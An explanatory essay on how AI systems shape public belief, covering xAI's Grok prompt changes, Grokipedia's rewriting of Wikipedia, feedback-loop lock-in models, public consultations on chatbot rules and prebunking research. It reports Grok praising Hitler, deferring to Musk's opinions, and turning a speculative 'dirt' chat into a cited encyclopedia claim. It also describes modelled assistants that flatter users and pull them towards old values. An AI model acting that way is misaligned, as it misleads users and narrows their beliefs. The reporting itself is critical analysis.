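In February 2025, people on X found a new line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, told them that an employee had added it without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had no part in it (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder (2025) quotes him calling the change "obviously not in line with our values". xAI removed the line after users complained.

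The line was a clear case of dismissal because it sorted sources by their conclusions. It would exclude a newspaper with an excellent record for reporting that Musk had spread a falsehood, but keep a careless website that did not report this.

The later instructions are harder to judge. In May, xAI warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, which is reasonable advice. In early July it went further and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily rolled the prompt back. The Decoder, summarising an analysis by the *New York Times*, reports that new instructions on 11 July told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and that on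 15 July xAI restored a version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

The assumption about the media remained in Grok's instructions after the scandal, but in a fairer form. By 13 July, the prompt for the new Grok 4 model applied it to X users as well. The prompt also instructed the model to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions.

These published prompts are a useful but incomplete record. xAI blamed the July episode on an instruction that began "You tell it like it is", but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published.

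Even a true warning about bias can mislead if it doesn't give the bias's direction. Suppose a newspaper criticises a conservative policy 90% of the time when the policy is bad and 60% of the time when it is good, and otherwise praises it. Its criticism is weak evidence, multiplying the odds that the policy is bad by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. But its praise multiplies the odds that the policy is good by 0.4/0.1, or 4. A careful reader would discount the criticism and take the praise seriously. A model that has learned only that the newspaper is "biased" may discount both.

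### The case for a rival to Wikipedia

Musk and his allies have a better argument against Wikipedia than their insults. In September 2025, David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and added that it often comes first in Google's results and is now a trusted source for training AI models. Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025) reproduces the post, to which Musk replied by announcing Grokipedia. If Sacks is right about the bias, it would affect both search results and many chatbots, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

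There is some evidence of slant in both Wikipedia and language models. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, cite research that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia articles to use more negative language about right-of-centre public figures than left-of-centre ones. They also cite an argument that Wikipedia is biased partly because its editors are mostly Western, young, white and male. For language models, they cite several studies that place most leading models left of centre.

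The evidence is weaker for the press. Musk calls Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" because it accepts established news outlets as valid sources. Jamieson and Cappella answered a similar charge from Limbaugh by citing 59 studies that found little or no bias, but those studies all date from before 2008, and newspapers may have changed since.

A rival encyclopedia could be worth having even if it were less accurate than Wikipedia, as long as it made different mistakes. Readers could compare the two and look harder wherever they disagreed. For this to work, the rival's authors would have to do their own checking and use sources good enough for a disagreement to be informative.

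### How Grok rewrote Wikipedia

In June 2025, Musk said that Grok would rewrite the body of human knowledge and that xAI would then retrain on the result. Grokipedia, which opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, looks like a start on the rewriting. Musk said in September that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, half true, false or missing, and "remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context" (Fortune (2025)).

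Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles within three days. They split each article into short passages and scored how close in meaning these were to the matching Wikipedia article, with 1 as the maximum. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these scored 0.90 on average. The rest averaged 0.77, which may reflect little more than a shared subject. But some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

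Grok departed furthest from Wikipedia on disputed subjects. About 93% of articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Grok was also more likely to rewrite the articles Wikipedia rates highest than the short, poor ones that most needed work.

The two encyclopedias share 57 of their 100 most-cited websites, but they differ in what else they rely on.

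| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream news outlets among the 100 most-cited sites | 40 | 29 |
| Academic sites among the 100 | 2 | 19 |
| Social media and other user-written sites among the 100 | 5 | 9 |
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |

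Musk could fairly object to the last three rows, since they rely on the opinions of Wikipedia's editors to judge a rival. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the foundation behind Wikipedia, though he did this study independently. He and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites, and got a similar result. Most citations in both encyclopedias have no rating on either scale. Even without ratings, Grokipedia's 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 of Infowars are objectionable, and Wikipedia cites neither site.

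Vlahos and colleagues compared 1,394 pairs of articles about government ministers around the world, taken from Wikipedia and a later version of Grokipedia. Four language models, including Grok, rated the articles' neutrality and judged 39% of Grokipedia's and 30% of Wikipedia's to be biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's slightly favoured socially liberal politicians. A politician's ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's.

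Even Grok rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. The judges varied widely in strictness, with Claude calling 25% of articles neutral and the Chinese model DeepSeek 87%. The team has not yet checked the ratings against those of human readers. All four models may also have learned what neutral writing looks like partly from Wikipedia, which could bias them in its favour. The ratings barely changed when the team removed its Wikipedia-style definition of neutrality from the instructions, but the models could still have acquired a preference for Wikipedia in training.

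Grokipedia is therefore a poor second opinion in most cases. It has often copied Wikipedia, so agreement between the two adds little. Where they differ, Grokipedia's sources are often worse, and PolitiFact found that the new material tended to be unsupported, misleading or opinionated. Grokipedia can still be useful for small facts. In a November 2026 article titled *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, credited it with finding obscure details online. But it had two entries on him, and one mixed up his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name.

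### Correcting an encyclopedia that edits itself

Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. In the early months the median decision took about three minutes. Grok also submits suggestions to itself, and by early 2026 it was submitting most of them, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits to 34,519 Grokipedia pages. Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual ones until late April 2026, when decisions stopped without any announcement. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and the SpaceX page still did not mention the company's June stock market flotation, though several users had suggested adding it. Some suggestions that Grok had accepted now appeared as "rejected", apparently because a mass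 rewrite in March had removed the passages they were attached to.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta writes that Grokipedia's original entry on her falsely claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. Anyone who made a similar complaint between April and September would have got no answer. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that updates resumed in September and Grok began processing suggestions again. DiResta and Robertson had published their findings the month before, but xAI may have been planning the change anyway.

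The freeze affected friendly and hostile corrections alike, so it was not a dismissal of critics. But people who wanted to challenge an entry had nobody to argue with, whereas on Wikipedia they could have read earlier arguments about a passage and joined in.

### Whether Grok's users are in an echo chamber

xAI's prompts lowered the model's trust in outsiders, as an echo chamber does with its members. Something like an echo chamber's extra trust in insiders appeared in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or immigration. It didn't do this when someone asked for the best type of mango. The prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, The Decoder notes, and xAI later said that it had stopped the behaviour. Before the July changes, Grok had often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues,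 according to Platformer.

The prompts changed how the model treated the press, but they gave users no reason to distrust newspapers. Someone who asked about a tax cut might have received an answer that gave newspapers less weight, with no hint of the change. For that user, the effect is closer to an epistemic bubble than to an echo chamber.

Grokipedia gives its readers reasons to distrust other sources. Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia Wikipedia* quotes Grokipedia's entry on Wikipedia, which alleges "systemic ideological biases". The entry on media bias in the United States opens by defining it as a left-liberal slant in the major outlets. The entry on Rhodesia, the former white-minority state in southern Africa, attributed criticism of the regime to "institutional biases" in mainstream academic and media sources. Jamieson and Cappella found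 the same method in conservative media.

The studies of Grokipedia measured its text, not whether readers accept these entries or how much they trust other sources. The site received an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, and many of those visitors may have looked up one fact and left. They don't need to share any belief to use the site, and they don't form much of a community. Regular users of Grok on X who also read Musk's posts about the "legacy media" are more likely to be in an echo chamber. To test this, researchers could compare how readily these users and similar people who don't use Grok believe an accurate newspaper report.

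Grok also kept using the press. Grokipedia's most-cited sites include the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the BBC. Readers can open the links to them, though Limbaugh's listeners followed mainstream news too.

Outside criticism did change Grok, which counts against calling it self-sealing. Complaints from X users ended the February instruction, and public outrage led xAI to withdraw the July prompt temporarily. Criticism worked better when people could point to the exact words or to a shocking post than when they objected to the general attitude to journalists. When reporters wrote to xAI about Grokipedia, they received an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

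### Whether xAI retrained Grok on the result

Retraining would matter more than any prompt. A prompt can make a model discount a newspaper report, but the report still exists and xAI can delete the instruction in minutes. If xAI trained a model mainly on text that Grok had corrected, reports that Grok had labelled false would be missing from the training data or appear only in Grok's version. If Grok was wrong, the next model would have less evidence to correct the mistake.

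The studies of Grokipedia document the rewriting, but they don't report that xAI has retrained Grok on the result. Vlahos and colleagues mention training on Grokipedia only as something that future models might do. This doesn't show that xAI has abandoned the plan, because outsiders can read Grok's published prompts but can't inspect its training data. Other developers could also train on Grokipedia by accident, since it has over six million public pages.

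A smaller version of the loop has already happened without any retraining. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations between X users and Grok. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok described its findings as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia, which Grok writes, then included one of these claims near the start of his entry and cited the conversation as the source. Such links are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, but other companies' chatbots also cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson report an estimate of 356,000 chatbot citations of Grokipedia, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

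Researchers could look for signs that a later Grok model was trained on Grokipedia by collecting errors that appear only there, such as a date that Grok made up. If the model repeated many of them with web search switched off, it probably learned them from Grokipedia.

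## A simulated AI adviser that learns from the people it advises

The loop between AI and public values could bring a model's own output back into its training without anyone noticing, whereas xAI would know if it had retrained Grok on text that Grok had corrected. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when this feedback would make a whole population settle on a false belief. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant.

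### How users' views come back to them

Everyone in their model is estimating the same unknown number, such as the temperature of a lake. In each round, every user takes one measurement, which is right on average but contains a random error. The users never talk to each other. Each has a private estimate, the average of their own measurements, and a shared belief, which combines the private estimate with the AI's latest report. Users tell the AI their shared beliefs but not their private estimates. The AI combines the beliefs and reports the result to everyone.

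Every report has a weight, which is in effect the number of measurements behind it. Qiu and colleagues call this "precision", the statistical term for one divided by the variance. Listeners can discount the weight: the AI multiplies each user's weight by λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's weight by λ₂. A value of 1 means accepting the reported weight in full, and 0.1 means treating ten reported measurements as one. Qiu and colleagues put these values in a grid called the trust matrix, with a row for each listener and a column for each speaker. The entry for one user listening to another is zero.

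Suppose there are N − 1 users and one AI. After t rounds, a user has taken t measurements, so

user's weight = t + λ₂ × (AI's weight one round earlier).

The AI adds up what the users report. If it takes no measurements of its own, which makes no difference to the condition for lock-in, then

AI's weight = (N − 1) × λ₁ × (a user's weight one round earlier).

Combining the two equations gives

user's weight = t + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × (a user's weight two rounds earlier).

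The last term includes measurements already counted in t. Suppose Maria measures 12 degrees and tells the AI. The AI's next report moves slightly towards 12. Maria takes this as new evidence and adds it to her own measurements, which already include the 12. She reports her new belief, and the AI counts the 12 again because it treats her belief as independent of anything it has told her. The other users hear the AI's report too, so their beliefs also carry the 12 back to the AI.

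Qiu and colleagues think developers make this mistake in real life when they treat people's ratings as an independent source of truth, and users make it when they see chatbots as neutral third parties. If users reported only what they had measured themselves, the AI's own claims would not be fed back to it, and the loop would disappear. But people can rarely tell which parts of their opinions came from a chatbot.

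### The point at which a group stops learning

Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies an old measurement's weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If 100 users and the AI trust each other at 0.09, this factor is 0.81. Each trip then returns less weight than the one before, so new measurements can eventually outweigh old ones, and the group's shared belief approaches the truth.

If 100 users and one AI trust each other at 0.12, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.44, where N is the total number of users and AIs and λ₁ and λ₂ are the trust in each direction. When this product is above 1, old measurements gain weight on every round trip between the users and the AI. After 20 trips, or 40 rounds, that weight has grown almost 1,500-fold, so a measurement from round 41 will always carry less weight than one from round 1. With 100 users and one AI, any trust above 0.1 in each direction exceeds the threshold.

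Above the threshold, the probability that the shared beliefs settle on the truth is zero. Qiu and colleagues print this result with the symbol for the private estimate, but their proof is about the shared belief. The private estimate can't be what they mean, because it is the average of a user's own measurements and so approaches the truth whatever the AI does. Users in the model have enough evidence of their own to find the right answer, but they believe the AI's version instead.

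The group can end up close to the truth even though it has zero chance of reaching it. In the example with a trust of 0.12, its final answer is about as accurate as an average of the first 11 rounds, or 1,100 measurements, with a typical error about 3% as large as that of a single measurement. The more serious problem is that the group stops learning while its confidence keeps rising. If everyone's thermometer read two degrees too high for the first 20 rounds and worked perfectly afterwards, the faulty readings would keep about 97% of the weight in the group's answer forever. Without the loop, later readings would gradually correct the mistake.

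Nobody has measured these trust values, so it is hard to say whether real chatbots are above the threshold. With a fixed λ₁, a large enough public always exceeds the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each member of a large group less, so a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave all its users together the weight of one user, the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The result therefore depends on whether training adds people's views together or averages them, though neither description fits exactly because real training keeps no running count of measurements.

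Real people also don't update as steadily as the equations assume. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data on people who repeatedly revised their beliefs after hearing from an AI. On average they seemed to adjust only a little, but many reports didn't change at all, while fewer changed a lot. If the unchanged reports always came from the same people, those people would keep to their own measurements and find the truth, but the rest could still lock in. For example, if half of the 100 users ignored the AI and the other half trusted it at 0.24 instead of 0.12, the sum of the trust products would still be 1.44.

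Trust may also grow with use. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people's agreement with the AI in conversation rose from about 20% to 28.5%, while their independent reasoning did not measurably change. Agreeing more could be sensible if the AI was usually right, but in Qiu and colleagues' model it would move a group closer to the threshold.

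### One hundred simulated users

To see whether beliefs expressed in words would behave like the numbers, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 users and the authority they consulted. They chose four claims from a Reddit debating forum:

- Public discourse has become stupider since 2016.
- Population decline is good for future generations.
- *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics.
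- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, the authority received the group's beliefs and gave its own, and each user then updated their beliefs according to an assigned level of trust. Another model rated each belief from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the users ended up close together near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, even though their opinions about Ginsburg had started in two opposing clusters.

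One exchange shows double counting clearly. A simulated user thought that Ginsburg's refusal to retire was "a selfish choice", and the authority replied with the same sentence, word for word. The user called this "confirmation" and concluded that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

Part of the result comes from the instructions, which told the simulated users that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance. The authority had to choose one of the group's existing beliefs instead of writing a compromise. The extreme final positions are therefore weak evidence about real people. The loss of disagreement is more informative, because the users could have taken firm stances and still remained in two camps.

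The conversation also included no new facts, so the simulation shows that opinions can converge but not that they would then resist evidence. Qiu and colleagues want to add evidence in later simulations.

Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in this kind of study. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that when a real person became more flattering, the model did too in its next turn, but when a simulated user did, the model became less flattering. A simulation could therefore miss some of the escalation between a chatbot and a person, though the simulated users were also more flattering from the start.

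*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a later experiment that tests the double counting more directly. In each of three rounds, a model was shown its own conclusion again, along with one to three simulated people repeating it. More people repeated it when the model was confident and they trusted the model, but none of them added evidence. After the third round, the model received a new piece of evidence.

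The team had trained some models to give less weight to reports derived from earlier ones. These models drifted less during the three rounds, responded better to the new evidence, and ended up closer to the right answer. On average, these measures improved by 65% to 77% for versions of Alibaba's Qwen and by 79% to 91% for versions of Microsoft's Phi. This is good evidence that a model can learn to avoid double counting in a test. Avoiding it would presumably be much harder outside the test, where people rarely say that a chatbot gave them an idea and no formula decides how many of them repeat it.

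### What changed when ChatGPT changed

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year, on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and general ones at the top. Their main measure of diversity was how far up the tree the branches of two randomly chosen concepts meet. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

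If the loop was narrowing people's ideas, the diversity of their messages should fall over time. The trend should also turn downwards when the website switched to a version that OpenAI had trained on newer human text. To check this, the team fitted separate curves to the data before and after each switch and looked for a sudden bend.

| Comparison | Diversity of value-related concepts |
|---|---|
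| GPT-4 conversations over time | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over time | Rose |
| Trend after each of three version changes | Turned downwards each time |
| The same heavy users after version changes | Fell, but not significantly |

The comparison of heavy users is the most relevant to whether individual people changed, because it accounts for differences between users and for the general trend over time. The team ran it with six combinations of measure and data. All six showed a fall, but only two were statistically significant.

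Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity dropped. Looking for a sudden bend rules out gradual causes, such as a slow change in who uses the website, but not an election or exam season that begins around the same date. A new version may also have different abilities and refuse different requests, which could change what people ask about without changing what they believe. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much each version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced.

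The rise among GPT-3.5 users also fits the hypothesis poorly. The team suggests that people may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but admits this would not explain the large difference in value-related concepts. They recommend randomised experiments in which a company or a browser extension would change the chatbot's answers for only some users. These could show what caused a drop in diversity, but a test of lock-in would also need to measure whether people still responded to new evidence.

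### An assistant that remembers who its user was

Qiu and colleagues' users all share one AI, whereas Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled a public in which everyone has a personal assistant that adapts to them. Their July 2026 model represents each person's values as a position in space. Each person also has a position that would best suit current conditions, and this changes over time. At each step, three things happen.

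1. The assistant's record of the user's values moves a fraction r of the way towards the user's current values.
2. The assistant pulls the user's values a fraction α of the way back towards that record.
3. Experience moves the user's values a fraction w of the way towards the best position.

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends. Without them, if the best position moves at a constant speed v, the user ends up behind it by a distance of

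(v / w) × (1 + α / r).

With Tomašev and colleagues' default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, r = 0.1 and α = 0.1), the user is 0.08 behind, compared with 0.04 without an assistant. If the assistant's pull is five times as strong, the user is 0.24 behind.

The user may not notice, because the distance between their values and the assistant's record is v / r, or 0.02, however strong the pull is. In the model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them more, and at a distance of 0.02 they would use it 99.8% of the time in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "trust trap", in which user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. Flattery makes it worse by hiding any remaining disagreement.

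In one simulation, conditions changed suddenly and drastically. People whose assistants had little influence on them recovered quickly, but people whose assistants had a strong influence stayed far from the best position and kept using their assistants.

The equations contain only part of this trap. Agreement determines how many tasks people delegate to the assistant, and so how well they do, but not the strength of the assistant's pull. Someone who stopped using the assistant would still be pulled back just as strongly. Tomašev and colleagues made this simplification deliberately. In a fuller model, people who disagreed with their assistant could escape its influence, which might weaken the lock-in.

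They also prove that any constant pull, however small, leaves users further behind. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the assistant learns about current conditions only from the user's past values. A real assistant might tell its user about a change before they would otherwise notice it.

The assistant could also hide the change. The model comes closest to an epistemic bubble in an extended version, where people see conditions partly through the assistant. The assistant replaces some of what they would have learned with its record of their old values. If it replaces half, the user in the default example is 0.18 behind instead of 0.08.

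### Who decides which values are out of date

The best position in the model is the set of values that brings people the most benefit under current conditions. This definition makes sense for some values, such as thrift, which suits a poor country but becomes less useful as the country grows richer. But conditions can also reward bad values. In a country sliding into fascism, people who stayed committed to equal rights would end up further from the values that brought rewards, so in the model they would count as badly adapted.

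Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change in values can be a moral necessity, that some changes erode human rights, and that an assistant loyal to its user's past values might then protect those rights. The model's more secure result is therefore that such an assistant slows changes in values, and whether the delay is harmful depends on the change.

The assumption matters more for one of their remedies, which is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever the user falls behind the best position. This requires knowing what that position is. Tomašev and colleagues say a real system would need indirect signals of it, but whoever chose the signals would be deciding whose values were out of date. Letting the assistant update its record faster seems a better remedy because it needs no judgement about the best values, though they warn that rapid updating might make the system swing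 back and forth.

In a version where institutions adjust to what people already value, the standard is even less independent. If institutions adjust at the same rate as people learn from experience, conditions change at half the speed set by outside forces without assistants, and at a third of it with assistants on the default settings. The best values then depend partly on what the population already believes, so agreement with them can't show that the population is right.

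In another version, the developer also gives every assistant a fixed set of values. Suppose two groups would do best at +1 and −1, and the developer chooses 0 as a neutral position. If the assistants give equal weight to the developer's values and their users' values, and the other settings stay at their defaults, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 without ever meeting. Each group is then halfway to a position that suits neither, though the developer might see this as welcome moderation.

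### What would make the loop self-sealing

In Qiu and colleagues' model, users give every new measurement full weight, and it fails to change their minds only because repeated copies of older measurements outweigh it. They do not distrust people who disagree with them, and they hold no belief that explains contrary evidence away. A user who learned how the loop worked could stop counting the AI's reports. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the assistant pulls people towards their old values without giving them any reason to reject new ones.

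A loop would need three more features to be self-sealing.

1. *The AI or its developer gives objectors less say because they object.* In Qiu and colleagues' equations, λ₁ would fall for any user whose belief was far from the AI's, much as O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists discounted distant colleagues. The objectors could then make any number of good measurements without affecting the result.
2. *The developer checks its values with a public that the AI has already influenced.* It would then treat the public's agreement as independent support.
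3. *The values themselves justify ignoring objectors.* For example, the developer's rules might say that the AI should follow mainstream opinion, so that a view's unpopularity becomes a reason to leave it out.

These features can reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of the public agree with a chatbot's position on some question, and 70% of people use the chatbot. If it persuades one in five of the users who disagree, support rises to 68% among users but stays at 60% among everyone else. A survey of the whole public would show about 66% support, with opposition down from 40% to 34%. If the developer considers only views held by at least 35% of people, it would stop considering the objectors' view. The next model would then follow the majority's view more closely and might persuade more people.

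The developer doesn't have to intend any of this, and each step could seem reasonable on its own. But the 35% rule is harder to defend because the chatbot helped push the objectors below that threshold.

### What happened when developers asked the public

AI companies have run several public consultations. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* had 1,000 demographically representative Americans rank and submit statements about making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results. The non-profit then worked with Anthropic, which asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for its chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Liao, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, from choosing whom to ask to training a model on the public's principles. According to Tomašev and colleagues, that model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than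 a comparison model and did equally well on standard tests.

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. It ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and later a larger consultation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of their disagreements.

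These changes are the best evidence that the loop is still open. OpenAI would have had no reason to make them if it had discounted people for disagreeing. Anthropic's participants could add their own rules as well as vote on existing ones, according to the company's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), so they could raise an objection that nobody at Anthropic had thought of.

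Objectors still had less influence in some parts of these exercises. In one OpenAI study, participants rated six criteria for a good answer and could add their own. OpenAI did not show these added criteria to anyone else, according to its alignment blog, so only the person who wrote each one rated it. A criterion that many people would have supported could therefore look like one person's concern. The questions also came from scenarios that covered the Model Spec's own principles, which would make it harder to find problems that the document ignores.

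*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the principles most of Anthropic's participants chose would govern the model even for users who had rejected them. This is ordinary majority rule, and objectors can still argue for a different result next time.

Everyday training may be worse in this respect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that existing methods of fine-tuning models on human feedback often don't account for whether the raters are representative, and treat their disagreement as noise. Averaging away a minority's ratings is different from distrusting the minority, but in both cases their objection may have no effect on the model. The paper recommends choosing a set of rules with methods from multi-winner voting, which elect several options together.

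The sampling problem is harder to avoid. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that the public should have a say because AI is already shaping how people work and communicate on a mass scale. If so, AI may also be shaping what people tell the project's organisers. Anthropic sought a sample that matched the country by age, gender, income and geography, but such a sample could still consist mostly of people who use chatbots every day.

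OpenAI found that people largely agreed with the Model Spec. They may have agreed because the rules were good, because ChatGPT had made the rules familiar, or both. Comparing frequent users with people who have never used a chatbot would help separate these explanations, but non-users may be the hardest to find. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, an event about its grants for democratic input, lists recruiting people "across the digital divide" among the challenges that the ten funded teams faced.

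Consultations are also only one way the public influences a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the document changes as the company learns about users' preferences and how its models work in practice. Companies should learn from users, who are often the first to notice a bad rule. But users' preferences partly reflect the models they have been using, so a company that wants to know whether its rules are good should give more weight to harms that users can describe than to how satisfied they are.

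The 2023 answers are especially valuable because people gave them when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Developers could put the same questions to a new sample and look for views that have become rarer. This wouldn't prove that chatbots had caused the change, but it would show developers which objections to look for among people who don't use chatbots.

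## Prebunking games, and a chatbot that argues with conspiracy believers

Psychologists who study misinformation mostly worry that people accept too much of what reaches them. Some have tried to make people harder to mislead by warning them in advance about false claims or misleading techniques, an approach they call prebunking, or inoculation.

### Weakened arguments as a vaccine

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. A vaccine can contain a weakened virus that trains the immune system without causing illness, and McGuire thought weakened arguments might similarly help people resist stronger ones. He tested this on "cultural truisms", beliefs his participants had hardly ever heard anyone attack, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for a truism, while others read a few objections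 to it, each with a reply. When McGuire then presented a strong attack, the second group held on to the truism better than the first. They also better resisted objections they hadn't seen before.

*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes how inoculations still often combine a warning that someone will attack your view with an advance reply to the attack. In one study, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, and gave them facts and arguments against the misleading claims. This partly protected participants when they later saw the full misinformation.

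McGuire's method taught people to defend a belief they already held, whether or not it was true, so a cult leader could use it to inoculate followers. Many researchers now teach people to recognise misleading techniques instead. One early version addressed news articles that give a false impression of balance between climate scientists and contrarians. Reading such articles lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree, and *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that explaining the technique to readers beforehand reduced its influence.

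The best-known example is Bad News, a browser game by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. As Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe it in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, players spend about 15 minutes in the role of a fake news creator, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. In the first study, in 2019, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of three false and two true news items before and after the game. Their ratings fell for the false items and barely changed for the true ones.

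These players had chosen to take part, and the study had no control group. *Good News about Bad News* (2020) reports a randomised experiment with a control group. In that experiment, the game lowered the ratings of false items by 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 in the original study.

Videos can reach more people than games. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). They tested the videos in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. They report that the videos made people better at recognising these techniques and at telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy, and improved their decisions about what to share.

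People can recognise a manipulative technique without being able to tell whether a report is true, though, because a true report about a famine may use very emotional language and a false one may be calm. They may also fail to use what they have learned when nobody is testing them. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation about emotional manipulation in a social media feed and found that it had limited effect (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

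### Better judgement or more suspicion

If people rate false stories as less reliable after a game, they may have become better at telling false from true, or just more willing to call anything false. Researchers can separate these two effects with signal detection theory.

The theory assumes that each news item seems more or less fake to a reader, who flags it as false if that impression passes some threshold. False items seem more fake on average, but some true items seem more fake than some false ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the difference between how fake the average false item and the average true item seem, measured in standard deviations. A reader can move the threshold without changing d′.

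Suppose readers flag 60% of false items and 30% of true ones before a game, and 75% and 45% afterwards. To calculate d′, convert each percentage into a position on the bell curve (a z-score) and subtract:

- Before: z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78
- After: z(0.75) − z(0.45) = 0.674 − (−0.126) = 0.80

The readers catch more fakes, but they are hardly better at telling false items from true ones. If they had flagged 75% of false items and still only 30% of true ones, d′ would have risen to 1.20.

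Extra suspicion does more damage when most news is true. If 900 of the 1,000 items in a feed are true, its readers will catch 15 more false items after the game and wrongly flag 135 more true ones.

Average ratings can hide a shift in readers' threshold for flagging items, especially when the true items are easy. Suppose readers flag 44% of false items and 5% of true ones before a game, and 59% and 10% afterwards. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, is about 1.5 both times, although the larger rise in flags for false items (15 points, against 5 for true ones) makes it look as though the game worked mainly on those.

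### The dispute over the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspected that something like this had happened in the published research. They reanalysed five studies of Bad News and of Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. Their measure of how well readers tell true items from false ones runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, and does not depend on how readily readers call items false. In the randomised Bad News experiment, it rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among players and from 0.70 to 0.71 in the control group. Players also became much more inclined to call items false, unlike the control group.

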